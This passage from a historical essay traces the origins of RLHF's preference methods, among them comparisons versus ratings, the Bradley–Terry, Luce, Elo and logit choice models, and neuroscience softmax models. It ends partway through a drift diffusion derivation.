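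Researchers in machine translation similarly choose between marking the errors in one translation and judging two translations side by side. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) explicitly takes the second method from Thurstone and from studies of how teachers mark essays, and estimates that ranking translations this way costs about a third less than detailed error marking. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, summarize a translation study in which annotators also agreed more when they compared translations side by side.

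By 2020, engineers could treat the case for comparing instead of scoring as common knowledge. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020), a paper on evaluating chatbots, says that perception is inherently relative and cites examples from image retrieval and age estimation to support the use of comparisons.

### The test in the 2017 paper

Christiano complained about rating in his blog post, and in the 2017 paper he and his colleagues extend the complaint to people in general. They say they used comparisons mainly because people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. They present this as their experience and give no measurement or citation alongside it.

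"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" tested whether a network learns better from comparisons or from scores, using an artificial judge instead of people. In one version, the judge compared two clips by their true rewards. In the other, it gave the network the exact total reward of each clip, and the network learned to predict that number by minimizing the squared error. Comparisons worked much better on the simulated robots, even though an exact total contains more information than a comparison and the judge made no errors. On the Atari games, the two methods often gave quite different results, but neither was consistently better.

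The paper attributes the first result to the size of the rewards, which varied a great deal in the robot tasks and so was difficult to predict. Suppose one clip has a true reward of 2 and another a reward of 200, and the network's prediction is 10 per cent out on both. The squared errors are 0.04 and 400, so training concentrates almost entirely on the second clip. A comparison only records which clip should have the higher total, so the label is the same whether the second clip earned 3 or 200. In the Atari games, the team had already cut every reward down to little more than its sign, which removed the difficulty for both methods. They could not do that with the robots, because the relative size of the rewards matters for learning to move.

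The paper gives two separate reasons for using comparisons, but its experiment is relevant to only one of them. The experiment used a judge that makes no mistakes, so it can't show whether people are more consistent when they compare. And if the scale of the rewards caused the problem, rescaling the scores differently might have removed much of the advantage of comparisons.

### Ratings and preferences for the same items

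For a long time nobody could test this properly on language models, because datasets had either ratings or preferences. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues published both for the same answers in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024). Their annotators saw a question with two answers, rated each from 1 to 5, and then said which was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. The team trained reward models on each kind of data and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which the model has to score the better of two answers higher.

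A model trained to predict the helpfulness ratings scored 93.0. One trained with the ordinary pairwise loss, which ignores how strong a preference is, scored 91.5. Multiplying that loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to the strength of the preference raised the score to 92.7. Training the ratings model further with the weighted pairwise loss gave 93.7. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as training uses everything the annotators said. Preferences did add some detail, since annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5 per cent of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

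This was a fair test of the two training methods, but a weaker test of whether to ask people for scores or comparisons. The annotators saw both answers while they rated, so their ratings were already partly comparisons. *MENLO* (2025) suggests that this matters, at least for language models acting as judges. The models gave more accurate scores when they saw two answers side by side than when they saw one at a time, so the benefit evidently doesn't depend on human moods or memory. The gains were up to 12.4 per cent on one measure and 18 per cent on another.

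Zhao's team compared the two methods more cleanly, although with Chinese paintings instead of text. Fifteen experts, five for each of three kinds of painting, judged 150 works using both methods, on five qualities such as brush technique and composition. The team measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the experts rank the works identically and 0 if their rankings have nothing in common. W was 0.795 for preferences and 0.697 for ratings, and it was higher for preferences in 14 of the 15 combinations of painting type and quality. Each expert gave 612 comparisons but only 50 ratings per quality, which would itself make the preference rankings steadier, but the team reports that the advantage remained when it equalized the number of judgments.

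The team still needed the ratings. Preferences ranked the paintings but did not show whether the best one was any good, so the team used paintings with widely agreed ratings to set the scale. Without these reference paintings, two methods of turning preferences into scores gave clearly different results.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, take the objection further. If one language model corrects a dangerous medical answer while another slightly improves two harmless ones, the second wins two comparisons out of three, although the first has done far more good. They prove that no training method that uses only such choices can always find the model that people would prefer overall. Their remedy is to ask how much a person would pay to replace one answer with the other. They collected such amounts for more than 25,000 pairs, and the labellers reported that each took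 only 6 to 10 per cent longer than a plain choice, which weakens the usual case against asking how strong a preference is. A model trained on the amounts predicted new ones with 56 per cent less squared error than a model trained on choices, which is not very surprising, since the second had no amounts to learn from. The labellers were still comparing two answers rather than scoring each one separately.

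*Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) notes that a thumbs up or down can take less effort than a comparison, and that comparisons are most useful later, for ordering the few items still in contention. Neither format makes people agree about taste. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), 25 people rated each answer to an open-ended question, and their ratings varied far more on some answers than on others.

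### Borrowed or found again

Psychologists used comparisons first, and some engineers took the practice from them. Shah's team used Thurstone's model and cited him, and so did the translation researchers of 2025. Psychology had less influence on web search. Carterette's team mentions a study by M. E. Rorvig, listed in their references as *The simple scalability of documents* (1990), that used an idea from mathematical psychology to argue for preference judgments. They describe it as support for their work, but name Joachims's research on clicks as the closest to their own.

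The evidence suggests that RLHF did not get the idea of asking for comparisons from psychology. Christiano's team cites Wilson and colleagues, which already explains the form of the question, and the reasons the team gives for it are its own experience and a difficulty in training networks. The team had to convince sceptics about the cost of human judgments, so it had good reason to cite research showing that comparisons are quicker and more reliable, and Shah's paper had been available for three years. The team probably didn't know this research, or didn't think the point needed support.

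They may well have been right about the second. Opticians ask which of two lenses is clearer without being expected to credit Fechner. Reading psychology also wouldn't have led people to comparisons in particular, since Rensis Likert's 1932 rating scale comes from the same discipline. RLHF's use of comparisons is thus a documented borrowing from preference-based reinforcement learning, while the argument for using them looks like an independent reinvention. Later writers who attach Thurstone's name to this part of RLHF are crediting him retrospectively, unless Wilson's team or its predecessors got the idea from him.

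## Turning a difference of scores into a probability of choice

Turning people's comparisons into scores requires a rule for how often the item with the higher score should win. Thurstone used the normal curve. RLHF uses the logistic curve, which several people had arrived at before 2017 for largely unrelated purposes: ranking chess players, comparing roast pork, explaining why people confuse similar signals, and predicting how commuters travel.

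### Chess and roast pork

The earliest known statement of the formula is by Ernst Zermelo, whom mathematicians know mainly for the axioms of set theory. If everybody in a chess tournament plays everybody else, one can simply add up the points. Zermelo wanted to rank players when some pairs had met more often than others, so that a high total might only mean weak opponents. In a paper that most writers date to 1929, he gave each player r a positive strength u_r and assumed that r beats s with probability

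u_r / (u_r + u_s).

A player of strength 3 therefore beats a player of strength 1 in three games out of four. Zermelo then looked for the strengths that made the actual results of the tournament most probable. This method is maximum likelihood, which the pairwise loss also uses. For a fixed list of competitors, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability Zermelo maximized. He applied the method to the New York tournament of 1924, which Emanuel Lasker had won. Lasker, who was also a mathematician, wrote to Zermelo in 1929 to praise the paper.

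In *Introductory note to 1928*, Glickman remarks that Zermelo simply asserted his formula, although Thurstone was using the normal curve for the same kind of problem at the time. Glickman suspects that Zermelo came to maximum likelihood, then quite new, through statistical mechanics, and thinks it unclear whether he knew the work of R. A. Fisher, the statistician who had developed the method.

Zermelo's paper had almost no effect for decades. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, after whom the model is usually named, published the model in 1952 with nearly the same method of calculation. They did not cite Zermelo and, as far as is known, reinvented the model independently. The earliest citation of Zermelo's paper that Glickman could find in the literature on paired comparisons dates from 1955. In 1957, Lester Ford derived some of the same results, apparently without knowing about Zermelo's work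 or Bradley and Terry's.

In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley (1982) explains that he came to the subject while working on statistics for tests of taste and smell. People's senses tire quickly in these tests, so it helps to give them only a few samples at a time. Statisticians call this an incomplete block design, because each sitting covers only some of the items, and the smallest possible sitting is a pair. Bradley describes the formula as a heuristic extension of the binomial, the model for repeated coin tosses. With two items, a taster picks the first with probability p_1 and the second with probability p_2. These add up to 1, so p_1 equals p_1 / (p_1 + p_2). Bradley and Terry used the same ratio for each pair when there were more than two items, which did not require a theory of how tasters make their choices.

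One of their examples was tiny. Two judges tasted pork from pigs on three diets, which *Pork Tasting Data*, the documentation of a dataset for the statistical software R, lists as corn, corn with a peanut supplement, and corn with a large peanut supplement. Each judge compared each pair of diets five times. Bradley gives the number of times each judge chose each diet, and the strengths that fit those choices best:

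| Diet | Judge 1: choices (strength) | Judge 2: choices (strength) | Both: choices (strength) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 (0.05) | 7 (0.53) | 8 (0.25) |
| Second | 7 (0.47) | 5 (0.30) | 12 (0.43) |
| Third | 7 (0.47) | 3 (0.17) | 10 (0.33) |

Judge 1 disliked the first diet and Judge 2 liked it best. Pooling their choices hides this disagreement, so the diets hardly seem to differ. The test statistic for the pooled data is about 1.1, and statisticians would normally need it to exceed 6 to rule out chance. The statistic for the disagreement between the judges is 8.5. Reward models usually pool people's choices in the same way, and Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, warn that these models may have trouble with people whose viewpoints differ.

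A larger taste test, with 372 comparisons of four versions of one product, shows how the fitting works. Every version starts with a strength of 0.25. Each round divides a version's number of wins by a sum over its opponents to get its new strength. Each opponent adds to that sum the number of times the two versions were compared, divided by their combined strength. Version 1 won 66 of its 251 comparisons, and every pair of strengths initially adds up to 0.5, so the sum is 251 / 0.5, or 502, and the new strength is 66 / 502, or 0.131. Rescaling the four strengths to a total of 1 makes it 0.137. After about ten rounds, the strengths settle at 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) credits Zermelo with this procedure too, and notes that an extraordinary number of papers have been written about it.

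Nobody in the test had compared version 3 with version 4, but the fitted strengths imply that version 3 would win 62 per cent of the time, since 0.229 / (0.229 + 0.143) is 0.62. The model's main attraction is that it can be used to predict comparisons nobody made, but this depends on an assumption that could be wrong. Four items make six pairs, each of which might have its own probability, but the model has only three numbers to adjust once the total is fixed. Bradley tested whether giving each pair its own probability fitted the data significantly better, and it did not. He reports that the model usually fitted well in his own work on food and consumer products, and that when it failed, one item often had some quality that the others lacked.

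### From ratios to differences

The formula in RLHF contains a difference, whereas Zermelo's and Bradley and Terry's contains a ratio. To get from one to the other, define the score of item i as the logarithm of its strength, r_i = log p_i, so that p_i = e^(r_i). Then

p_i / (p_i + p_j) = e^(r_i) / (e^(r_i) + e^(r_j))

= 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_i − r_j)))

= σ(r_i − r_j).

The second line comes from dividing the top and bottom by e^(r_i). In the taste test, version 2 has a score of log 0.5193 = −0.655 and version 1 has a score of log 0.1082 = −2.224. The difference is 1.569, and σ(1.569) is 0.828, the same probability the ratio gives. A reward in RLHF is thus the logarithm of a Bradley–Terry strength. Multiplying all the strengths by 10 would add 2.303 to every score without changing the probabilities. Zermelo therefore had to fix the total strength, which he set at 100 in his chess example, much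 as Christiano's team fixed the mean of its rewards.

The formula becomes a function of a difference only after taking logarithms, so it matters who took them first. According to *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?*, a note on a related model for exam results, Zermelo did not see that logarithms would put his players on a linear scale. Bradley and Terry did see this, and advised readers to base any discussion of differences between items on the logarithms. In 1953 Bradley wrote the model with the logistic curve, so the link function used in RLHF was available in statistics, in its present form, six years before Luce's book.

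### Luce's axiom

R. Duncan Luce reached the same ratio in 1959 from an assumption about behaviour, which he called the choice axiom. A diner offered fish, beef and pasta might order fish with probability 0.5, beef with probability 0.3 and pasta with probability 0.2. If the kitchen runs out of pasta, then under the axiom fish and beef keep their ratio of five to three, so the diner orders fish with probability 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625.

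To state this generally, let T be the full menu, S a shorter menu made from it, and x an item on both. The axiom is

P_T(x) = P_T(S) × P_S(x).

The probability of choosing x from the full menu equals the probability of choosing something in S, multiplied by the probability of choosing x when S is all there is. Dividing by P_T(S) gives P_S(x) = P_T(x) / P_T(S), and P_T(S) is just the sum of the full-menu probabilities of the items in S. If we use those probabilities as weights and write them as v, then for a menu of two items

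P(x over y) = v(x) / (v(x) + v(y)).

This works as long as none of the probabilities is 0 or 1. Any multiple of the weights will do equally well.

Bradley and Terry had chosen the ratio because it was convenient, but Luce derived it from a claim about how people choose, and that claim can fail. In the standard counterexample, a commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus the other half. If the bus company adds an identical blue bus, the axiom requires the car and the red bus to remain equally likely, so each of the three options gets a probability of one third. A real commuter would probably still drive half the time. This failure does not arise in reward models that learn only from pairs, because they never have to handle more than two options at once. But the axiom also implies that odds multiply across pairs, and this does apply to those models. If A beats B by odds of three to one,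 and B beats C by three to one, A has to beat C by nine to one.

Dumoulin and colleagues treat Luce's rule as a hypothesis about the people who label data. Under this hypothesis, each person has an implicit probability distribution over outputs and chooses between two outputs in proportion to their probabilities. They prove that a reward model trained with the usual pairwise loss then learns the logarithm of that distribution, up to a constant. As an illustration, they simulated a judge whose distribution had two humps, one narrow and one broad, drew about 33,000 random pairs, and trained a small network on the judge's choices. The exponentials of the network's scores reproduced both humps. But if the judge follows another rule, the same training can produce a badly adjusted system. They call the right rule an empirical question, which the 2017 paper does not investigate.

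### Shepard and the joint name

Shepard's 1957 article is about the mistakes people make when they confuse similar things. For example, a person who has learned a different response to each of several colours will sometimes see one colour and give the response for a similar one. In Shepard's account, the weight of each response falls off exponentially with the psychological distance between its colour and the colour shown. With only two colours at distance d, the right response has weight e^0 = 1 and the wrong one has weight e^(−d). The probability of a correct answer is the right response's share of the total weight, which is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), or σ(d).

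That is the formula used in RLHF, but d is a distance between two stimuli and the participants aren't expressing preferences, so the experiment would be an unlikely starting point for a theory of preference. Shepard's model includes an exponential, while Luce's ratio by itself only requires the weights to be positive. Christiano's team describes the probability of choosing a clip as depending exponentially on its total reward, so a name joining Luce and Shepard would suit that description.

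The joint name may also be a clue to where Christiano's team learned the rule. For what they call the Luce choice rule, Dumoulin and colleagues cite Shepard's article and a 1963 work by Luce, and then refer to Sanborn and Griffiths (2007), who had used the rule to let people's choices stand in for a step in a sampling algorithm. Dumoulin's team probably didn't copy the pairing of Luce and Shepard from the 2017 paper, since Christiano's team cited Luce's book and not the 1963 work. The pairing seems to be a habit of researchers who build computational models of the mind. One of the 2017 authors may have picked it up from them, though a 2023 paper is only indirect evidence of what people were saying in 2017.

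Experimental psychologists also knew Luce's rule as a rival to Thurstone's. Kornbrot (1978), in *Theoretical and empirical comparison of Luce's choice model and logistic Thurstone model*, compared it with a version of Thurstone's theory that used the logistic curve instead of the normal one, for judgements in which people sort stimuli into categories.

### The economists' logit

In the 1970s the economist Daniel McFadden made the same formula a standard tool for studying choices between separate options, such as ways of getting to work. His version assumes that a traveller picks the option with the highest utility. Part of that utility, V, depends on things an economist can measure, such as cost and time, and the rest is random as far as the economist can tell. If the random parts are independent and follow a particular skewed bell curve, the double exponential distribution, then the traveller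 chooses option i with probability

e^(V_i) / (sum of e^(V_j) over all the options).

With two options, the probability of choosing the first is σ(V_1 − V_2). This model is close to Thurstone's account of variable responses but assumes a different distribution for the randomness. When people choose among three or more options, the double exponential is the only distribution for the independent random parts of McFadden's utilities that satisfies Luce's axiom. For pairs, other distributions give the same probabilities, so data on pairs alone can't show which of these accounts is correct.

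Economists recorded that they drew on psychology here. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, names the Luce model among the three main subjects of his survey. The 2017 paper's references don't document a similar link from economics to RLHF, but people who teach RLHF now make that connection themselves. Truong's *Human Preference Models*, a set of lecture slides from Stanford, presents RLHF as an application of choice models and lists Luce's book and a paper by McFadden and Kenneth Train as reading. Because the slides make the connection in retrospect, they are weak evidence of where the 2017 formula came from.

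### Elo's points

Arpad Elo was a physicist who rated chess players. The American chess federation introduced his system in the early 1960s and the world federation adopted it about ten years later. Zermelo's method calculates all the strengths at once from a complete set of results. Elo needed something that officials could work out by hand for thousands of players who kept improving or declining, so he adjusted the ratings after the games:

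new rating = old rating + K × (S − E).

S is the result, 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. E is the result that the ratings predicted, and K is a constant, such as 20. In the version that most people now quote, a player who is D points ahead has an expected result of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

This is the logistic link in different units. Because 10 equals e^2.303, a lead of D points corresponds to a reward difference of 2.303 × D / 400. A lead of 100 points is a reward difference of 0.576, which gives a probability of σ(0.576) = 0.640. A reward difference of 1 equals about 174 points.

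Elo's adjustment is a step of gradient descent on the pairwise loss. The derivative of the loss with respect to the winner's score is −(1 − E), so the step adds a small multiple of 1 − E to the winner's score and subtracts the same amount from the loser's, as Elo's rule does. If K is 20 and a player rated 1600 beats one rated 1500, 1 − E is 0.36 and the winner gains 20 × 0.36 = 7.2 points. If the lower-rated player had won, the favourite would have lost 12.8 points. Training a reward model makes the same correction after each comparison, but by changing the weights of a network instead of an entry in a table.

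For a draw, S is 0.5, and Elo's rule is a gradient step on the average of the losses for a win and a defeat. Christiano's team treated ties between clips the same way. Zermelo had also suggested counting a draw as half a win for each player. The idea is so natural that the agreement is no evidence of copying.

By most accounts, however, Elo himself used the normal curve. He treated a player's performance in a single game as normally distributed with a standard deviation of 200 points, which amounts to Thurstone's Case V with σ = 200, and the American federation changed to the logistic curve later. Glickman, on the other hand, writes that Elo's system was based on the model in Zermelo's paper, which is the logistic one. The two statements are easier to reconcile if Glickman meant the general approach, in which a difference of strengths predicts the result. In the range where most games take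 place, the curves are almost impossible to tell apart:

| Lead in points | Reward difference | Expected result, logistic | Expected result, normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.638 |
| 200 | 1.151 | 0.760 | 0.760 |
| 400 | 2.303 | 0.909 | 0.921 |
| 800 | 4.605 | 0.990 | 0.998 |

If Elo did use the normal curve, his book is an unlikely source for a logistic link, and Christiano's team was right to claim only that the two systems are analogous. His original rule would also only approximate a gradient step, because the derivative of the loss for the normal curve contains an additional factor that grows with the gap between the players, and S − E omits it. Elo therefore probably did not derive his rule by differentiating a loss.

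The two curves differ mainly in the tails. At a lead of 800 points, the weaker player wins about once in 101 games on the logistic curve and once in 428 on the normal one. In training, this difference matters when someone makes a choice to which the model gave a very low probability. With the logistic link, the loss for such a choice grows roughly in proportion to the gap in scores, and the gradient never exceeds 1. With the normal link, the loss grows roughly with the square of the gap and the gradient has no upper limit, so a single careless choice can change the scores much more.

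Bradley found the two models so similar in practice that he likened the choice between them to a familiar one in biological assay, where researchers can use either curve to estimate how a drug's effect depends on its dose. He mentions a comparison by Fleckenstein, Freund and Jackson on tests of typewriter carbon paper. He stayed with the logistic version because more extensions of it existed.

### Allowing for careless answers

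Christiano and colleagues did not in fact apply the logistic formula just as they printed it. They assumed a 10 per cent chance that the person answers at random, which changes the probability of choosing clip A to

0.9 × σ(S_A − S_B) + 0.05.

The last term is 0.05, not 0.10, because a random answer favours A only half the time. If A's total is 2 higher than B's, the probability falls from 0.881 to 0.843. The probability never rises above 0.95, however far ahead A is. The paper explains that people make errors at a constant rate, even when one clip is obviously better, whereas the plain formula allows almost no errors in such cases. It lists this adjustment among several changes that helped in early experiments.

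The effect on training is larger than one might expect from the change from 0.881 to 0.843. Suppose the network correctly gives A a score 6 higher than B's, but the person presses the wrong key and chooses B.

| | Plain formula | With 10 per cent random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given to the choice of B | 0.002 | 0.052 |
| Loss | 6.00 | 2.95 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.998 | 0.043 |

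With the plain formula, this one mistake produces a gradient about as large as any comparison can. The random-answer term reduces that gradient almost to zero, but barely changes the gradient for an ordinary correct answer at a difference of 2, from 0.119 to 0.112. The drawback is that the term also tends to suppress the gradient when a choice strongly contradicts the network's scores and the scores are wrong.

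Psychophysicists have long had the same problem. Somebody watching for flashes of light will miss a few very bright ones because of a blink or a lapse of attention. If the fitted curve has to reach 100 per cent for bright flashes, a handful of such misses can flatten the whole curve and make the observer seem less sensitive than he or she is. The usual remedy is to fit

γ + (1 − γ − λ) × F(x),

where F is the S-shaped curve, γ is the rate of positive answers when there is nothing to detect, and λ, the lapse rate, is the rate of misses when the signal is unmistakable. With γ and λ both at 0.05 and the logistic function as F, this is the 2017 formula exactly.

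Christiano's team cites no source for its version. The match is closer than the one with Shepard's distances because the purpose is the same as well as the formula. But anyone who has watched contractors judge hundreds of clips at a few seconds each would expect some wrong key presses, and mixing in a constant is about the simplest way to allow for them. Without a citation or a recollection from the team, independent reinvention is the better description. The usual formula for language models, as Liu and colleagues present it, has no such constant.

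### How much of this is psychology

People sometimes say that the loss in RLHF comes from psychology. The works behind the link function come from several fields:

| Work | Author's field | Purpose | Cited in the 2017 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zermelo, 1929 | Mathematics | Ranking chess players | No |
| Bradley and Terry, 1952 | Statistics | Taste tests | Yes, after revision |
| Shepard, 1957 | Psychology | Confusions between stimuli | Yes |
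| Luce, 1959 | Psychology | Choice in general | Yes |
| McFadden, 1970s | Economics | Choices between separate options | No |
| Elo, 1978 | Physics | Rating chess players | Yes, as an analogy |

A mathematician published the formula thirty years before Luce's book, and the statisticians Bradley and Terry published it again seven years before the book, so psychologists did not invent it. The claim of a psychological origin is more defensible for the name, since the team first used the psychologists' name for the formula. Statisticians had also drawn on psychology earlier, because the method of paired comparisons, which Bradley and Terry named in their subtitle, was first used in psychology.

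Luce's choice axiom added a reason to expect people to choose in this way. The 2017 paper did not use the axiom to justify its formula or test whether the contractors' odds multiplied as the axiom implies, so RLHF took nothing more substantial from psychology than a name.

A more radical objection is that none of these predecessors matters, because logistic regression alone would have produced the formula. The wording of the 2017 paper gives this some support. It calls the loss a cross-entropy and the formula a softmax, both everyday terms in machine learning. A softmax exponentiates several scores and divides each result by their sum, and most neural networks that sort inputs into categories end with one. Treating clip A and clip B as the two categories, with their total rewards as the scores, gives the formula. Machine-learning researchers had also already trained networks on pairs with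 this loss, in a web-search method called RankNet. Glickman likewise notes that Zermelo's model, the oldest version, is a logistic regression in which one player has the value 1, the opponent −1 and everybody else 0.

However, Zermelo and Bradley and Terry reached the model without starting from logistic regression, which became a standard technique only later. Logistic regression also supplies only the curve, not the idea of giving each clip its own score and subtracting one from the other. A network could instead take both clips as input and output a probability directly, as the comparison function in Christiano's blog post does in a slightly different form. It could then represent circular preferences, but it would not supply a reward. For 100 items, a model that treats each pair separately needs 4,950 probabilities, whereas the Bradley–Terry model needs 99 scores once one of them is fixed.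 The model's substantive assumption is that each probability depends only on the difference between two scores, and Thurstone's normal version shares it.

But the team may not have taken the restriction from Thurstone or Bradley and Terry. It wanted a reward for a reinforcement learning algorithm, so it had already decided that every clip would have a total, and subtraction is an obvious way to compare two totals. The link function still counts as a documented borrowing from Bradley and Terry and from Luce, because the paper cites them at the formula and that is ordinarily enough. This holds even if the team looked up their names only after writing down a softmax over two totals.

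## Whether neuroscience supplied the step from choices to rewards

A link function predicts choices from scores. Training a reward model goes the other way, estimating the scores that best explain people's choices. Cognitive neuroscientists do something similar when they use an animal's or a person's choices to estimate how much the chooser values each option. This similarity might suggest that preference-based learning began in their laboratories.

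Hardly anyone seems to have argued in print that neuroscience supplied the step from choices to rewards. The closest published statement is in a robotics paper, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, in which Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) taught robots what people want from demonstrations and from choices between trajectories. They modelled the choices with a softmax over total rewards, which they describe as "backed by neuroscience and psychology". Only one of the four works they cite for this is neuroscience, a 2006 brain-imaging study by Nathaniel Daw and colleagues. The other three are Luce's book, a textbook on travel choices, and a study of how children work out what other people like. Neuroscience can also support a model without being its source. Two of the team used the same softmax again in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*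 (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024), where they called it "a common noise model" and did not mention neuroscience there.

According to *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), however, researchers moved from demonstrations to comparisons because of how economists view preferences.

Still, neuroscience has a better case than its supporters have made. By 2006 neuroscientists were giving each option a hidden value, turning the values into choice probabilities with a softmax, and fitting the model to people's choices by maximum likelihood. They had also found brain activity that followed the fitted values. This work was published eleven years before the Christiano team's paper, and two members of that team knew the field first-hand. Dario Amodei had written his doctoral thesis on recording from neural circuits, and Shane Legg had done postdoctoral research at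 the Gatsby Unit in London, where Daw and Peter Dayan had worked on the 2006 study. The team could therefore have borrowed from this work. Whether it contained anything for them to borrow depends on what the neuroscientists were fitting and where they had found their formulas.

### Pigeons and the matching law

In the oldest of the relevant experiments, in 1961, the psychologist Richard Herrnstein put pigeons in a box with two keys to peck. Each key had a timer that made food available at irregular intervals, and the food stayed available until the bird next pecked that key. Herrnstein varied the average intervals but kept the total across both keys at about 40 rewards an hour.

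| Average interval, first key | Average interval, second key | Rewards per hour | First key's share of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 min | 3 min | 20 and 20 | 50% |
| 2.25 min | 4.5 min | 26.7 and 13.3 | 67% |
| 1.8 min | 9 min | 33.3 and 6.7 | 83% |

The birds divided their pecks in nearly the same proportions. Herrnstein's matching law states this as

B_1 / (B_1 + B_2) = R_1 / (R_1 + R_2),

where B counts the pecks on a key and R counts the rewards from it. The right-hand side has the form of the Bradley–Terry model, with rewards as strengths. Taking logarithms turns it into σ(log R_1 − log R_2), so a key that pays twice as often has a lead of log 2, or 0.693, and gets two thirds of the pecks.

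But Herrnstein knew R, because he had set the timers and could count the rewards. He was predicting choices from rewards, whereas a reward model must infer rewards from choices alone. The birds also had a reason to divide their pecks, since food might be waiting at the poorer key. A contractor labeling data who thinks one clip is better gains nothing by sometimes choosing the other. The matching law shares a formula with the pairwise loss, but no documented link connects them.

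### Monkeys, slot machines and hidden values

Leo Sugrue, Greg Corrado and William Newsome brought a version of Herrnstein's task into neuroscience in 2004. Their monkeys looked at a red or a green target to earn juice, and the researchers changed the relative payoffs without warning. The monkeys adjusted too quickly for a count of rewards over the whole session to explain their behaviour. Sugrue's team assumed instead that a monkey keeps a running total of the juice from each colour, in which older rewards gradually fade, and chooses in proportion to the totals.

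Suppose a reward loses half its weight with each trial. If red gave juice on the last trial and two trials before that, its total is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. If green gave juice on the trial in between, its total is 0.5. The model then gives red a probability of 1.25 / 1.75, or 0.71. The researchers also recorded from neurons in the parietal cortex that are active before eye movements. These neurons fired more when the target they responded to had recently yielded a larger share of the juice.

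The value in this model is hidden because nobody can observe a monkey's running total, but the researchers could calculate it from the juice they had delivered once they had estimated how fast the influence of old rewards fades. They used Herrnstein's ratio as the choice rule instead of a softmax.

Brian Lau and Paul Glimcher came closer to the pairwise loss in 2005. They gave two monkeys a similar task and predicted each choice with a logistic regression:

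log(P_right / P_left) = weighted past rewards + weighted past choices + a constant.

Both sums count events on the right as positive and events on the left as negative, so the model is a logistic function of the difference between two values. Fitting it by maximum likelihood minimizes the same loss as in RLHF. According to the fitted weights, recent rewards influenced the monkeys more than older ones, and earlier choices also had an effect, whether or not they were rewarded. RLHF ordinarily has no term for the effect of earlier choices. Lambert and colleagues raise the related concern that people's preferences may shift as they label many examples in a row, while training treats every choice as independent.

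Lau and Glimcher needed only statistics and the psychology of matching for their formula. Psychologists had already written a more general matching law as a linear relation between the logarithms of the choice ratio and the reward ratio, and logistic regression is the natural way to apply such a relation to single choices.

Daw's team, whose study the roboticists cite, did use a softmax. Fourteen people lay in a brain scanner and played four slot machines whose average payoffs drifted slowly up and down. The players had to balance exploiting the machine that seemed best against exploring the others, which might have improved. The model of their behaviour has two stages:

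1. After each payoff, the player moves the estimate for that machine part of the way towards the payoff. If the estimate was 50, the payoff is 70 and the player goes 30 per cent of the way, the new estimate is 56. The proportion depends on how uncertain the player is about the machine.
2. The player chooses machine i with a probability proportional to e^(β × estimate_i), where β sets how strongly the choice depends on the estimates.

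If β is 0.1 and the estimates are 60, 50, 40 and 30, the probabilities are 64, 24, 9 and 3 per cent. With only the first two machines, they would be 73 and 27 per cent, the same as the pairwise loss gives for a reward difference of 1. Daw's team compared this rule with one that explores at a fixed rate regardless of the estimates, and found that the softmax described people's choices better. Adding a bonus for uncertain machines didn't improve the description. An area at the very front of the brain was more active when people chose a machine without the highest estimate.

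Here too, the scientists knew every payoff. They fitted β and a few other numbers that describe how a person learns and chooses, but not what the person was trying to get. In reward modelling, the experimenters would not know the payoffs and would have to infer them from the choices. Daw's estimates also differ from rewards because they are predictions of future payoffs, which reinforcement learning researchers call values.

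Newsome had also worked on "choice probability", a neuroscience term that has caused some confusion because it sounds like the output of a softmax. It measures how well the firing of one neuron predicts an animal's decision when the stimulus stays the same. For example, if researchers draw one trial on which a monkey reported upward motion and one on which it reported downward motion, the choice probability of a neuron tuned to upward motion is the chance that it fired more on the "up" trial. A value of 0.5 means no relation, and typical neurons in the classic studies were only slightly above that. The calculation doesn't assign values to the options, so it can't have been a model for reward learning.

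### Which way the softmax travelled

Daw's team took its three candidate rules from reinforcement learning, where the softmax was already a standard way to make an agent explore. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto had described it in their 1998 textbook, and their chapter notes say it seems to go back to Luce's 1959 book. The softmax therefore went from mathematical psychology to reinforcement learning, then to neuroscience. Christiano's team consisted largely of reinforcement learning researchers, so they could have reached Luce's work much more directly through their own field than through brain imaging.

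More broadly, neuroscience and reinforcement learning have influenced each other. Subramanian, Chitlangia and Baths (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning and its Connections with Neuroscience and Psychology*, write that work on animal learning, psychology and neuroscience inspired many of the core ideas of reinforcement learning. In the other direction, *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) says that two classic algorithms, temporal-difference learning and Q-learning, have guided neuroscience for decades. The Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics' *Of Mice, Men, and Machines* (2024) describes this history as a path from nature to abstraction and back to nature.

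In one clear case, neuroscientists borrowed the step from choices to rewards from machine learning. *NeuRL* (2022) presents a method that uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer what reward a subject is pursuing, then relates the recorded firing of neurons to that reward. By then the 2017 paper was five years old, and inverse reinforcement learning was more than twenty years old.

Neuroscience may still have something to offer as an explanation of why people's choices would follow a softmax. In the drift diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978, a decision-maker gathers noisy evidence until the total reaches one of two limits. If the evidence drifts towards the better option at a rate v, the limits are a and −a, and the noise has variance s² per unit of time, then the probability of choosing the better option is

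1 / (1 + e^(−2va / s²)).

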